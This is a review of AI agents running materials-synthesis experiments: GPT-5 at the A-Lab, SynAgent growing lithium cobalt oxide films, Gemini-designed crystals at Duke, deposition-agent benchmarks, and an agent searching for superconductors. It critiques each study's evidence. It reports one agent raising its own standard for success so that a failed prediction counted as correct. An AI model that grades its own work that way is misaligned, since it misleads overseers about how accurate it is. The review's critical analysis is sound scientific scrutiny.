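The abnormality-detection agent looks for results that don't fit those of similar samples, such as an unexpected phase or an unusually high conductivity. One call to GPT-5 picks out the odd sample, and another suggests a cause and designs an experiment to test it by changing the composition, the temperature or both. For example, a spinel containing iron and indium conducted better than plain Li₂FeCl₄. To test whether the missing lithium or a hidden indium impurity was responsible, the agent proposed a sample with the same lithium shortage but no indium, an experiment a careful chemist might well have done too. That sample reached 0.043 mS/cm, compared with 0.011 for Li₂FeCl₄, so the indium was evidently not needed for the higher conductivity.

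The pattern-finding agent looks for trends across many samples and extends them to new compositions. The iron experiment had shown that extra metal can replace some of the lithium, and the agent applied this finding to manganese. The resulting Li₁.₈Mn₁.₁Cl₄ had a conductivity of 0.0175 mS/cm. Fei and colleagues describe this as more than a tenfold improvement on Li₂MnCl₄, but their supplement lists a conductivity for Li₂MnCl₄ ten times higher than the main article does, which would make the improvement only threefold. They also call the result an independent rediscovery of a similar composition that chemists published in 1984. GPT-5's training data may have included that work, so it is hard to establish that the rediscovery was independent.

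This agent cannot choose a temperature. A fixed rule sets it at three-quarters of the average melting point of the ingredients.

After sample 289, a version assisted by Bayesian optimisation replaced the pattern-finding agent. The optimiser scores 5,000 random compositions, penalising each extra element, and passes 40 varied candidates to GPT-5, which selects some and may adjust them slightly. GPT-5 therefore makes the final choice, whereas in CRESt the optimiser made it.

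Before each experiment, ordinary code checked the proposal against fixed rules. The ingredients had to be in stock and the charges had to balance. The abnormality-detection agent could not exceed a temperature limit, because evaporating chlorides could poison the glovebox's gas purifier. Scandium chloride is expensive, so the rules limited its use and barred the two pattern-finding agents from proposing it. The rules also barred agents from repeating a composition at the same temperature. This saved furnace time, but it meant the agents could not learn how much two samples made from the same recipe would differ.

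### One success in 75, then four

Fei and colleagues counted a sample as a success if it was more than 80 percent spinel by weight, had no large unexplained peak in its XRD pattern, and had a conductivity above 0.05 mS/cm, about a twentieth of what battery developers generally want. None of the initial human-designed samples succeeded. Among the agents' proposals, the success rate rose from 1.33 percent in the first 75 samples to 5.33 percent in the last 75. Fei and colleagues present this rise as evidence that the system was concentrating on better chemistry.

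| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| First 75 agent-proposed samples | 1 | 74 |
| Last 75 agent-proposed samples | 4 | 71 |

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge such small numbers. Suppose the agents had learned nothing and the five successes had fallen at random among the 150 samples. The chance of a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would be

p = 2 × [C(75,0) × C(75,5) + C(75,1) × C(75,4)] / C(150,5) ≈ 0.37

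where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. A difference this large would therefore appear more than a third of the time without any learning, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the agents improved. They may have improved all the same, since the test had little chance of detecting it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 1.33 to 5.33 percent, the team would have needed more than 300 samples in each group.

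One of the four late successes, sample 324, also seems to have only just qualified. It was 81.3 percent spinel by the automated fit, so a threshold of 85 percent would have excluded it. That would leave three late successes against one, and p would be about 0.62.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not all be due to GPT-5. The last 75 samples include the whole period in which Bayesian optimisation supplied candidates, and sample 324 came from the version of the agent that used it. There was no parallel campaign with the optimiser alone. The initial human-designed samples are not a fair comparison either, because they included a broad survey of metal combinations and 14 random compositions meant to test whether the robots could handle them.

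The best conductivities do suggest progress. No sample exceeded 0.1 mS/cm before the eighth batch, and several did afterwards. Fei and colleagues have published the full dataset, so anyone could look for a trend in the conductivities, which are far more informative than pass-or-fail results.

The agents also tried a wide range of metal combinations. The campaign's samples included 124 of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 metals, though this count includes samples designed by humans.

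### A better conductor from a hotter furnace

A chloride of lithium, manganese and scandium had the highest conductivity, 0.144 mS/cm, among the samples that Fei and colleagues single out. The abnormality-detection agent arrived at this compound over several rounds.

| Sample | Composition | Temperature | Conductivity (mS/cm) | Spinel by XRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (human-designed) | Li₁.₅Mn₀.₅Sc₀.₅Cl₄ | 400°C | 0.046 | 93% |
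| 100 | Li₁.₅Mn₀.₅Sc₀.₅Cl₄ | 450°C | 0.064 | 98% |
| 168 | Li₁.₄₅Mn₀.₄₅Sc₀.₅₅Cl₄ | 450°C | 0.042 | 90% |
| 180 | Li₁.₅Mn₀.₅Sc₀.₅Cl₄ | 500°C | 0.053, at first recorded as 0.002 | Spinel, but with a poor match at low angles |
| 218 | Li₁.₆Mn₀.₆Sc₀.₄Cl₄ | 500°C | 0.035 | 91% |
| 266 | Li₁.₄Mn₀.₄Sc₀.₆Cl₄ | 500°C | 0.128 | 100% |
| 318 | Li₁.₄₅Mn₀.₄₅Sc₀.₅₅Cl₄ | 500°C | 0.144 | 100% |

Fei and colleagues attribute the weak early result to an incomplete reaction, which a higher furnace temperature fixed. Their main article gives 450°C for the first sample and 550°C as the final temperature, but the supplement, which describes each sample, gives 400°C and 500°C.

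Samples 168 and 318 support this explanation best because they have the same composition. At 450°C, a tenth of the product was leftover manganese chloride. At 500°C, none was left and the conductivity was more than three times as high. However, temperature made little difference to the three samples with equal amounts of manganese and scandium, which reached 0.046, 0.064 and 0.053 mS/cm at 400, 450 and 500°C. Each figure comes from a single sample, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation. To confirm the improvement, someone would have to make samples 168 and 318 several times.

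A later sample in this family shows that automated identification can still go wrong. Sample 342 contained equal amounts of manganese and scandium, but the automated fit gave 86 percent Li₃ScCl₆ and 14 percent Sc₇Cl₁₂. Neither phase contains manganese, so the fit was incomplete at best. Fei and colleagues checked all the patterns by hand after the campaign, when the agents had already used the automated results. They found that the software had identified the major phases but had sometimes missed small impurities or fitted several spinels to a single peak.

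### A conductor that may owe its performance to an impurity

The other promising material contained lithium, manganese, iron, yttrium and indium. It conducted almost as well as the scandium compound and avoided the expense of scandium, but its XRD patterns kept showing lithium yttrium chloride or lithium indium chloride mixed in with the spinel. Both chlorides are known fast lithium conductors.

| Sample | Composition | Temperature | Conductivity (mS/cm) | Other phases by XRD |
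|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | Li₁.₅Mn₀.₅Y₀.₂₅In₀.₂₅Cl₄ (no iron) | 400°C | 0.119 | None |
| 199 | Li₁.₅Mn₀.₃Fe₀.₂Y₀.₂₅In₀.₂₅Cl₄ | 400°C | 0.140 | 29% lithium indium chloride |
| 226 | Li₁.₅Mn₀.₃Fe₀.₂Y₀.₂₅In₀.₂₅Cl₄ | 450°C | 0.062 | 35% lithium yttrium chloride |
| 324 | Li₁.₅Mn₀.₂₅Fe₀.₂₅Y₀.₂₅In₀.₂₅Cl₄ | 400°C | 0.136 | 19% lithium yttrium chloride |
| 350 | Li₁.₅Mn₀.₃Fe₀.₂Y₀.₃₅In₀.₁₅Cl₄ | 400°C | 0.111 | 33% lithium yttrium chloride, 5% iron chloride |

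The abnormality-detection agent flagged the lithium indium chloride impurity in sample 199 as possibly helping to carry the current. It proposed heating the same composition to 450°C to reduce the impurity, and set out in advance how to read the result. If the conductivity fell along with the amount of impurity, the impurity was probably contributing, but if the conductivity held up, the spinel was responsible. In sample 226 the impurity disappeared and the conductivity fell by more than half, so by the agent's rule the impurity had probably been contributing. However, the test did not isolate the impurity's effect, because an even larger amount of lithium yttrium chloride, another fast conductor, had formed in its place.

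The agents tried further compositions but never removed the impurity while keeping the high conductivity. Fei and colleagues think this suggests that the conductivity comes from the impurity. A simple estimate shows that it could. If lithium yttrium chloride conducted at 0.5 mS/cm and formed continuous paths through the pellet, a fifth of the sample would contribute about 0.1 mS/cm, most of the conductivity of sample 324.

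The iron-free sample 196 suggests otherwise, because its conductivity still reached 0.119 mS/cm even though the software found no impurity in it, but the software may have missed a small amount. A chemist could settle the question by making the spinel and the suspected impurity separately and measuring each, but the agents had instructions to concentrate on compositions that could form spinels.

This confusion is possible because a sample can meet the success criterion even if nearly a fifth of it is something other than spinel. Sample 324 meets the criterion, though its makers think its conductivity may not come from the spinel.

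### Explanations the laboratory could not test

The agents often explained high or low conductivity by cation ordering. The metal ions in a spinel, much like those in Ba₂ZrSnO₆, can mix at random or settle into a regular arrangement, and a regular arrangement may block the paths along which lithium moves. This is a reasonable idea, but Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the agents' ordering hypotheses. The laboratory could measure only XRD patterns and conductivity, and XRD distinguishes manganese and scandium ions poorly because they have similar numbers of electrons. Neutron diffraction would distinguish them much better.

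An explanation like this can fit almost any result. For sample 309, the abnormality-detection agent reduced the yttrium in an iron-free spinel, predicting that the lithium yttrium chloride impurity would disappear and that the conductivity would stay above 0.1 mS/cm. The impurity did disappear, but a lithium indium chloride took its place and the conductivity was 0.009 mS/cm. The agent had decided beforehand that a low conductivity without lithium yttrium chloride would point to temperature-driven ordering, which nobody could observe, so the failed conductivity prediction counted as evidence for that ordering.

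In the scandium series, the agents based an explanation on an incorrect conductivity value. The software first gave sample 180 a conductivity of 0.0022 mS/cm, nearly 30 times lower than that of the same composition made at 450°C. It was supposed to flag bad fits to the electrical data for human inspection, but this one passed the automatic check. GPT-5 proposed that equal amounts of manganese and scandium had formed an ordered arrangement at 500°C, and it designed samples 218, 266, 318 and 342 around that idea. When people reviewed the data, they corrected the value to 0.053 mS/cm, which showed that the conductivity had not collapsed.

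Fei and colleagues say the number was corrected after the eighth batch, but the agent still cited the old one in its reasons for samples 266, 318 and 342, all from later batches. One possible cause is the short notes that a language model wrote after every experiment for the agents to read later, which could still have contained the mistake after people had corrected the data.

The mistaken idea still produced the best scandium samples, because it led the agent away from equal amounts of the two metals. A good result is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. The test for sample 342 was also almost certain to succeed. The agent's target, as a sign that it had broken up the ordering, was a conductivity of ideally at least 0.03 mS/cm, but sample 180, in which the ordering was supposedly limiting conductivity, had already reached 0.053 mS/cm.

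Faulty measurements also complicate one of the ways in which Fei and colleagues assess the agents. They calculate how surprising each result was, given all the earlier ones:

surprise = −log(probability of the measured conductivity, according to a statistical model of the earlier data)

The abnormality-detection agent averaged 1.83, the pattern-finding agent 1.61 and the version with Bayesian optimisation 1.01. Fei and colleagues treat surprising results as informative, and they often are, but a bad fit can also produce a surprising result. The team had to revise 13 conductivity values during the campaign, one of which was originally more than 200 times too high.

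Fei and colleagues conclude that future systems need more kinds of laboratory measurement, to give agents better evidence. They also conclude that agents need calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty and should defer to people when unsure. In this campaign the agents gave detailed reasons and often a target conductivity, but the published proposals don't include a probability of success, so readers can't use them to assess how well calibrated GPT-5 was.

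Sample 180 is a good example of when an agent should have deferred. A nearly thirtyfold drop after a 50-degree change in temperature was a reason to have someone check the fit, or to make the sample again. But the workflow gave the agent no way to ask for a check, and the rule against duplicate experiments prevented it from remaking the sample.

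## Growing thin films with agents

At the A-Lab, people had written the software that turned each raw measurement into a number, and GPT-5 had no way to check the result. SynAgent, a system at the University of Tokyo, gives a language model more control over this analysis. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which agents running on GPT-5.5 made and characterised 18 thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, without human intervention. The agents chose the growth temperature and wrote the programs that analysed the films.

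### One variable and a written theory

The laboratory grows its films by sputtering, in which argon ions knock atoms off a solid block of lithium cobalt oxide and the atoms settle on a heated piece of sapphire. The team fixed the power, the gas pressures and the 90-minute deposition time, so the agent could change only the temperature of the sapphire, from 200 to 750°C in steps of 10°C. This gave it 56 options, whereas CRESt had hundreds of thousands of possible alloys.

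In a well-ordered film, layers of lithium alternate with layers of cobalt. One XRD peak, labelled 003, depends on this alternation. Another, labelled 006, comes from the spacing between neighbouring metal layers and survives even if the two metals mix at random. The team asked the agent to maximise the ratio of the two peaks:

order = I(003) / I(006)

A ratio near zero means the film has no useful layering. The ratio does not measure how well a film stores charge, and the team did not test this, so the films have reached the "made and identified" stage.

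SynAgent keeps a short document, called its "understanding", that sets out how temperature affects the film. Before each experiment, the agent picks one claim from the document, chooses a temperature to test it and predicts the ratio. Afterwards, it judges whether the result supported the prediction and rewrites the document. It has to choose a temperature that it predicts will give a good film in odd-numbered experiments and a bad one in even-numbered experiments. Takahara and colleagues added the experiments predicted to give bad films because language models tend to rely too much on prior knowledge and stay close to early successes.

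| Experiments | Temperatures (°C) | Expected result | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Good | 8.0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 700 | Bad | 0.001 | 35.6 |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | 710, 720, 730, 740 | Good | 29 to 34 | 31.8 to 35.5 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 400, 250, 500 | Bad | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.081 |
| 10 | 650 | Bad | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| 11, 13, 15, 17 | 660, 670, 680, 690 | Good | 48 to 60 | 55.0 to 61.6 |
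| 12 | 320 | Bad | 0.05 | 0.043 |
| 14 | 750 | Bad | 34 | 40.9 |
| 16, 18 | 620, 630 | Bad | 1 to 2 | 0.001 |

The agent started at 600°C, where it predicted the best films would form. When the first film failed, it concluded that 600°C was too hot and predicted that 700°C would be worse, but the 700°C film was well ordered. It then assumed that ordering began close to 700°C and predicted that a test at 650°C would fail, but that test gave the best film so far. Both of its biggest advances came from experiments in which it had to look for a failure.

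### What the four-region map says

Takahara and colleagues summarise the result as a map with four regions:

- Up to 630°C, the films have no useful order.
- Between 630 and 650°C, order appears abruptly.
- From 650 to 690°C, the films are at their best, with the highest ratio, 61.6, at 670°C.
- From 700 to 750°C, the films are well ordered but score lower, at 32 to 41.

In its final document, the agent divides the range slightly differently. It splits the cold region into smooth films at 250 to 320°C and films dotted with particles at 400 to 630°C, and treats the transition as a boundary. It also names 640°C as the next temperature to test, but the campaign had already run its allotted 18 experiments.

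The abrupt transition is the best-supported part of the map. The ratio jumps from 0.001 to 54.9 within 20 degrees. All seven films grown below that gap failed, and all eleven grown above it were well ordered. The choice of 670°C as the best temperature is much less certain, because the agent made only one film at each temperature and the team accepts that the small differences between 650 and 690°C may be ordinary variation between runs.

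By the agent's own count, the results supported 15 of its 18 predictions, but most of those 15 were easy. Each of the eight correct predictions of a good film was for a temperature 10°C above one that had already worked. Four of the correct predictions of a bad film were for 500°C or below, after a film at 600°C had failed. The predictions at 620 and 630°C were harder because both temperatures were between a known failure and a known success.

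The prediction at 750°C probably should not count as correct. An experiment of that kind supports the prediction only if the film fails, and this film's ratio was 40.9, higher than the 31.8 the agent had earlier accepted as a success at 720°C. By experiment 14 the agent had seen ratios above 60 and seems to have raised its standard. It could do this because there was no fixed threshold and it decided what counted as success.

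### Would an ordinary search have done as well?

The same laboratory had earlier given this task to a Bayesian optimiser, with the same temperature options and target. Takahara and colleagues say that SynAgent "likewise arrived at the optimal condition", but they did not compare the two methods with equal budgets, so there is no evidence that either is faster.

A search without AI could also have managed it. Someone who tested every 50 degrees from 200 to 750°C would use 12 films and find that 650°C was best. They could then test the remaining six at 630, 640, 660, 670, 680 and 690°C. If those films came out as SynAgent's did, they would also choose 670°C, and would have tested 640°C as well. A grid search over ten variables would need far too many experiments, but SynAgent has not yet been shown to handle such a problem either.

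The paper's main argument for SynAgent is that it produces a readable explanation as well as a good recipe. But a chemist could read the temperature regions off a graph of the 18 results, so the explanation is most useful if it is right about why the films differ. To explain those differences, the agent relied largely on electron-microscope images and on a tool it had written to measure them.

### The particle counter

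SynAgent starts with no analysis tools. After the first film was measured, a separate agent opened the data file, wrote a program to find the two XRD peaks and calculated their ratio. The main agent then identified bright specks in the microscope image and had a second program written to count them and measure their size and total area. The system allows up to three attempts at each program and saves it once it runs successfully on the current measurement. It used these two programs unchanged on the other 17 films.

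The team found that both programs agreed with manual analysis. But the automatic check covered only one failed film, so it could not show whether the XRD program would read a good film correctly. Takahara and colleagues warn that a model's prior knowledge can enter a campaign through the tools it designs. For instance, a model that associates bright specks with impurities may write a program that counts specks, then treat a high count as evidence of impurities. They do not report that this distorted their results, but it could happen with a program like their particle counter.

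| Film | Bright particles | Area covered | Ratio | The agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600°C | 263 | 6.3% | 0.001 | Too hot: lithium may be evaporating and other compounds separating out |
| 650°C | 49 | 4.6% | 54.9 | Particles can coexist with excellent order |
| 630°C | 128 | 6.4% | 0.001 | Too cold: particles probably show incomplete crystallisation or separation |

The agent first took the particles at 600°C as support for its mistaken hypothesis that the sapphire was too hot. After the 700°C film came out well ordered and free of particles, it took the same particles as evidence that 600°C was too cold. At 650°C it found that particles could be harmless, yet at 630°C it again treated them as a sign of failure. The program counted the particles accurately but measured only their brightness and area, not their composition.

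The agent may already have had the data to identify the particles. Its XRD scans ran from 10 to 120 degrees, a range in which many other crystalline compounds would show peaks if enough of them were present. After the 650°C film, its document listed inspecting these secondary peaks as a way to identify the particles. The agent could have requested one new program after every experiment, but it never requested one to inspect these peaks.

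The false explanation did little harm here because people had chosen the target, and the XRD ratio quickly contradicted the agent's prediction. If the agent had been allowed to define a good film as one with few particles, it might have rated the featureless, disordered films at 250°C above the excellent one at 650°C. Takahara and colleagues suggest that people or specialised checking agents review the generated tools. A laboratory could also test each tool on known good and bad samples before the campaign begins.

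### First-attempt crystals at Duke

SynAgent needed ten experiments to reach its best temperature range. In August 2026, Google and Haozhe Wang's laboratory at Duke University reported growing three two-dimensional semiconductors at the first attempt. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think model devised the recipes. The materials were molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide (Schmidgall, 2026, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*). The laboratory grows these single-layer crystals by chemical vapour deposition, in which hot vapours react and leave a solid on a surface.

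A published recipe often fails in another laboratory because it depends on a particular furnace or its operators' habits. In 孙's (2026) interview, *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* ("A materials scientist who dares to hand the lab to AI"), Wang says the team combined published recipes with the limits of its own equipment so that the model proposed only settings the furnace could reach. Wang calls the process a collaboration, not a fully closed loop, because people remain very important. According to TechFeed (2026), someone still had to load the samples by hand.

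The claim is based on one reported success for each of three materials. A method that worked only half the time would still succeed with all three one time in eight. None of these accounts describes a control, such as a student given the same papers and one attempt, or a published recipe run unchanged in the same furnace. 孙 says the work would otherwise have taken months of trial and error, while TechFeed says the model cut recipe development from days to minutes. Both are estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model.

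TechFeed reports that the crystals were also smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes. Schmidgall does not know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories. A quick first recipe could still save a good deal of time, since an optimiser or a student could improve it. A computer scientist at the National University of Singapore told 孙 that the next step is to turn single successes into a stable success rate.

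The same project took much longer with a less familiar recipe. The team wanted to make an MXene, a layered material here containing titanium and carbon, without the usual titanium tetrachloride, which is toxic and reacts violently with air. The AI suggested hexachloroethane, a powder that is easier to handle, and generated more than 200 recipes. The researchers ran about 25 experiments before they saw the expected peak. Schmidgall reports that the product resembles the intended MXene but that its atomic structure still needs to be confirmed. The first-attempt successes may therefore be better evidence of how well chemists already understand those three semiconductors than of how the model would do with a new process.

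### Trying an agent on a simulated reactor

Repeating an experiment many times is expensive, but a laboratory can test much of an agent's behaviour before connecting it to any equipment. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews how researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and elsewhere have done this, mainly for atomic layer deposition. This technique builds a film in repeated cycles. In each cycle, one gas reacts with the surface until no reactive sites are left, a purge clears the chamber, a second gas reacts with the new surface, and another purge follows. Chipmakers use the technique because each cycle adds a very small, predictable thickness of material.

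One test checks whether an agent can turn a request into the right command for the reactor. The researchers compare the command with a correct answer, so the agent doesn't need to run the reactor. A request may name the gases, such as ten cycles of trimethylaluminium and water, or only the product, such as ten cycles of alumina, in which case the agent has to work out which gases to use. Yanguas-Gil reports the agent's average score with different base models, where 1 is perfect.

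| Base model | Gases named | Only the product named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the later ones had closed most of the gap. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4 on both kinds of request, so a laboratory that upgrades its model should run the test again. The models struggled most with processes rarely described in the literature and with counterintuitive chemistry, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal. Even these requests had known answers, whereas Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether models can find new dielectric films.

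A harder test connects the agent to a simulated tool that returns noisy readings like those of a real instrument. The agent has to find the shortest gas doses that still give nearly the full growth per cycle, because longer doses waste gas and time. Yanguas-Gil ran an agent ten times under each set of conditions, across five simulated processes. It almost always reported success, and the growth was close to the maximum. But its search strategy and the dose times it settled on varied considerably between runs, even when it started from the same point.

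A simple model shows why good growth does not guarantee a good dose time. If reactive sites fill at a steady rate, then

growth per cycle = maximum growth × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

where t is the dose time and τ depends on the process. A dose of 3τ gives 95 percent of the maximum, and a dose of 5τ gives 99.3 percent. The second dose takes two-thirds longer for less than 5 percent more growth, a difference that noise could easily hide. An agent that stops at either point can reasonably say that the film grows well, but it has not necessarily found the shortest dose.

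SynAgent's campaign ran only once, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 would produce the same map again. Takahara and colleagues say they could not make a controlled comparison with Bayesian optimisation because the experiments ran one after another. Running each method from scratch a hundred times on a simulated furnace based on their 18 measurements would allow a rough comparison, provided that the language model had no prior access to the results.

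Yanguas-Gil also recommends testing whether an agent stops, asks for clarification and avoids harmful actions when it is unsure. Researchers could test this on a virtual tool by inserting a false reading like the one for the A-Lab's sample 180 and seeing whether the agent asks someone to check it or builds a theory around it.

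## From predicted materials to recipes that work in a laboratory

SynAgent and the Duke team grew materials that chemists had already made many times. For a new material, an agent has to find both a candidate worth making and a recipe that will produce it. Two projects in 2026 had very different results. A Chinese team using ElementsClaw, an agent that searches for superconductors, made seven promising candidates and found that six of them superconduct. On Material Discovery Bench, a test run by the start-up Discovered Materials, language models proposed more than 500 new insulating materials for computer chips, but only one came with a recipe that the grader considered worth trying.

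### How ElementsClaw picks a candidate

Below its transition temperature, a superconductor carries current with no resistance and pushes out magnetic fields. Chemists cannot reliably tell from a formula which compounds are superconductors, and after several decades the standard database, SuperCon, contains only about 2,000 ordered crystals. In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent designed to find new superconductors. The team comes mainly from Renmin University of China, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

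The agent combines a neural network called Elements with language models, mainly versions of GPT-5. Elements has a billion parameters, was trained on 125 million crystal and molecular structures, and does not process text. The team adapted it into tools that predict a crystal's transition temperature, classify it as a superconductor or not, estimate its stability, and generate a likely structure for a given formula. The language models read the literature and call these tools.

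The search began with crystals that were already in databases.

1. The temperature tool went through about 72,000 structures and kept the 1,524 with a predicted transition temperature above 4 kelvin (K), or 4 degrees above absolute zero.
2. A language model read the papers on those 1,524 and sorted them into 158 reported superconductors, 385 non-superconductors and 981 with no verdict.
3. The agent trained the classifier on the first two groups and ran it on the 981. It flagged 314.
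4. A series of filters removed known superconductors, toxic or radioactive elements, unstable structures and materials that are hard to make. This left 53.

Beyond running the prediction tools, the language model contributed mainly through the reading in the second step. It found 66 superconductors that were missing from SuperCon3D, a version of the database with crystal structures, and supplied the data on which the classifier depends. But single runs of GPT-5.4 found only 143 to 145 of the 158 superconductors, and three runs together found 154. Most misses occurred because the model did not recognise that the paper and the database described the same crystal using different repeating blocks of atoms. Researchers checked every reported superconductor by hand.

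People also steered the search more closely than the word "agent" suggests. In the dialogue that Li and colleagues publish, the agent identifies zirconium as common among the promising materials. A researcher then asks which element scores best alongside zirconium, and the agent names rhenium, based on only two compounds. The researcher also specifies the filters and restricts the final ranking to materials that contain zirconium or rhenium. All eight compositions that the team later made contain rhenium.

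### What came out of the arc furnace

| Composition | How the team arrived at it | Predicted transition (K) | Measured transition (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | Among the 53 from existing databases | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Zr₂VRe₃ | Among the 53 from existing databases | 11.1 | None in the bulk of the sample |
| HfZrRe₄ | Structure generated by Elements | Above 4 | 5.9 |
| HfZr₃Re₈ | Structure generated by Elements | Above 4 | 5.9 |
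| Hf₃ZrRe₈ | Structure generated by Elements | Above 4 | 5.7 |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | Database entry whose structure the agent revised | Not given | 3.5 |
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | Search of 2.4 million crystals | Above 9 | 6.5 |
| HfZrRe | Deliberate control, predicted to be unstable | Not applicable | Split into several phases |

The control behaved as the stability tool had predicted. Six of the seven real candidates became superconducting, a hit rate of 86 percent, but only four (57 percent) met the agent's own screening threshold of 4 K. The paper's abstract mentions only four new superconductors and leaves out HfZr₃Re₈ and Hf₃ZrRe₈, which are close relatives of HfZrRe₄.

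These are good rates, but five of the six successes are variations on ZrRe₂, which chemists already knew was a superconductor. Replacing some of the zirconium with hafnium or scandium gives HfZrRe₄, its two relatives and Zr₃ScRe₈, while replacing an eighth of the rhenium with vanadium gives Zr₄VRe₇. A chemist making such substitutions without an agent might also have succeeded often, but the paper does not make that comparison.

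The argument over the A-Lab's disordered crystals also applies here. Hafnium and zirconium are so similar that their atoms may be randomly distributed over the same positions in the crystal. HfZrRe₄ would then be more a blend of two known superconductors, ZrRe₂ and HfRe₂, than a new compound. Li and colleagues report that the XRD pattern closely matches the predicted structure, but a stricter test would also try to fit the pattern with the blend's structure. The superconductivity is real in either case, because the team measured it directly.

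The compound that failed, Zr₂VRe₃, had the highest predicted temperature of the seven and shared the classifier's highest confidence score, 0.986. A conventional quantum-mechanical (DFT) calculation, which took about two days, also suggested that it could superconduct, so using DFT as a check would have added false confidence in this compound. The team made the right crystal structure, but at most 1 percent of the sample behaved as a superconductor, probably because of an impurity.

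Li and colleagues attribute the failure to magnetism in the vanadium atoms, which their training data did not capture. Magnetism can break up the paired electrons that carry a supercurrent. The explanation is plausible, but Zr₄VRe₇ superconducts even though it also contains vanadium, in half the proportion. Measuring samples with intermediate amounts of vanadium would test the idea. The supplement presents the failure as a reason to use classifiers trained on real experiments, although the failed compound had already passed such a classifier with a top score.

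The predicted temperatures for Hf₂₁Re₂₅ and Zr₃ScRe₈ were also well above the measured ones. The temperature tool's average error of about 1 K is relative to values calculated by DFT, not to measurements. For known superconductors, its predictions were both too high and too low: 34 K for one form of molybdenum nitride (measured at 5 K) and 11.5 K for Nb₃Al (measured at 18.5 K). The Chinese newspaper report *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* ("Researchers use AI to predict superconductors; four made and shown to superconduct") (赵, 2026) repeats the 1 K figure without that qualification.

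The evidence for Hf₂₁Re₂₅ is weaker than for the other five successes. The strength of a sample's magnetic response shows roughly how much of it has become superconducting. Corrected for sample shape, this share ranges from 94 percent to about 3 percent across the six, and the lowest value apparently belongs to Hf₂₁Re₂₅. It may be low only because the compound had barely begun its transition at the lowest temperature measured. But a small impurity could produce a signal of the same size, and the sample was just over 95 percent pure by XRD. The team ruled out leftover hafnium, which superconducts only below 0.12 K. Cooling the sample further would show whether the rest of it becomes superconducting.

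Hf₂₁Re₂₅ was also the only success that needed a new recipe. The team made all eight compositions by arc melting, in which an electric arc melts a pellet of mixed metal powders on a water-cooled copper plate. They flipped and remelted each lump at least eight times to mix it thoroughly. Combining the metals in the formula's proportions worked for the other successes, but for Hf₂₁Re₂₅ it also produced HfRe₂, a known superconductor that would have confused the measurement. The researchers tried five ratios of hafnium to rhenium and got the purest product with about 43 percent more hafnium than the formula calls for.

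### Why a score of 0.996 leaves the number of real superconductors open

After most of these experiments, the agent ran its temperature tool and classifier on 2.4 million crystals. This took the equivalent of 28 hours on one graphics processor and produced 68,000 candidates. The team then searched the candidates for crystals that kept the rhenium framework of the earlier successes, found several, and made Zr₃ScRe₈. 赵 writes that the team has made four of the 68,000, but it had made three of those before the large search, so Zr₃ScRe₈ is the only compound it picked from the 68,000 and then tested.

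The classifier's score of 0.996 is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen superconductor above a randomly chosen non-superconductor. Perfect sorting gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Because each comparison takes one material of each kind, the AUC would be the same whether superconductors made up half of a collection or one in a thousand, but the number of false alarms would be very different. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that most of the materials the classifier labels as superconductors are superconductors.

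The share of flagged materials that are superconductors depends on three quantities: the proportion p of superconductors in the collection, the classifier's sensitivity (the share of superconductors it flags) and its specificity (the share of non-superconductors it does not flag).

share of flagged materials that are real = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the crystals in a collection of 10,000 are superconductors and that the classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97 percent. It flags 97 of the 100 superconductors, along with 297 (3 percent) of the other 9,900 crystals. Only 97 of the 394 flagged crystals, or about a quarter, are therefore superconductors. This fraction would be very different in a collection where superconductors were much more or less common.

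| Superconductors in the collection | Share of flagged materials that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

The test set that Li and colleagues used was close to the first row, with 155 superconductors and 161 non-superconductors. The classifier flagged 160 entries as superconductors, and 153 of them, or 96 percent, were. Its sensitivity was 98.7 percent and its specificity was 95.7 percent. At those rates, if 1 percent of the crystals in a collection were superconductors, 19 percent of the crystals it flagged would be superconductors.

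Those rates may overstate how well the classifier performs. The 316 test entries cover only about 54 distinct materials, roughly a tenth of the 543 the team labelled, because many entries are slightly different measurements of the same material. The team also used this test set to choose which version of the classifier to keep, which tends to favour a version that happens to do well on those entries. The language model was also told to use "common sense" to label ordinary salts and stable oxides as non-superconductors, even if nobody had tested them. If many of the 385 negatives came from that rule, the classifier had the easy task of telling salts from metals.

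However, the temperature tool also removes unpromising crystals, so superconductors should be more common among the crystals that pass both tools than in the collection as a whole. Of the 543 materials with a predicted temperature above 4 K and a published finding on whether they superconduct, 29 percent were superconductors. If that proportion also held among the 2.4 million, about 93 percent of the flagged crystals would be superconductors under the illustrative rates. It probably does not hold, because physicists tend to test materials that already look promising, while many crystals in the larger collection exist only in a computer.

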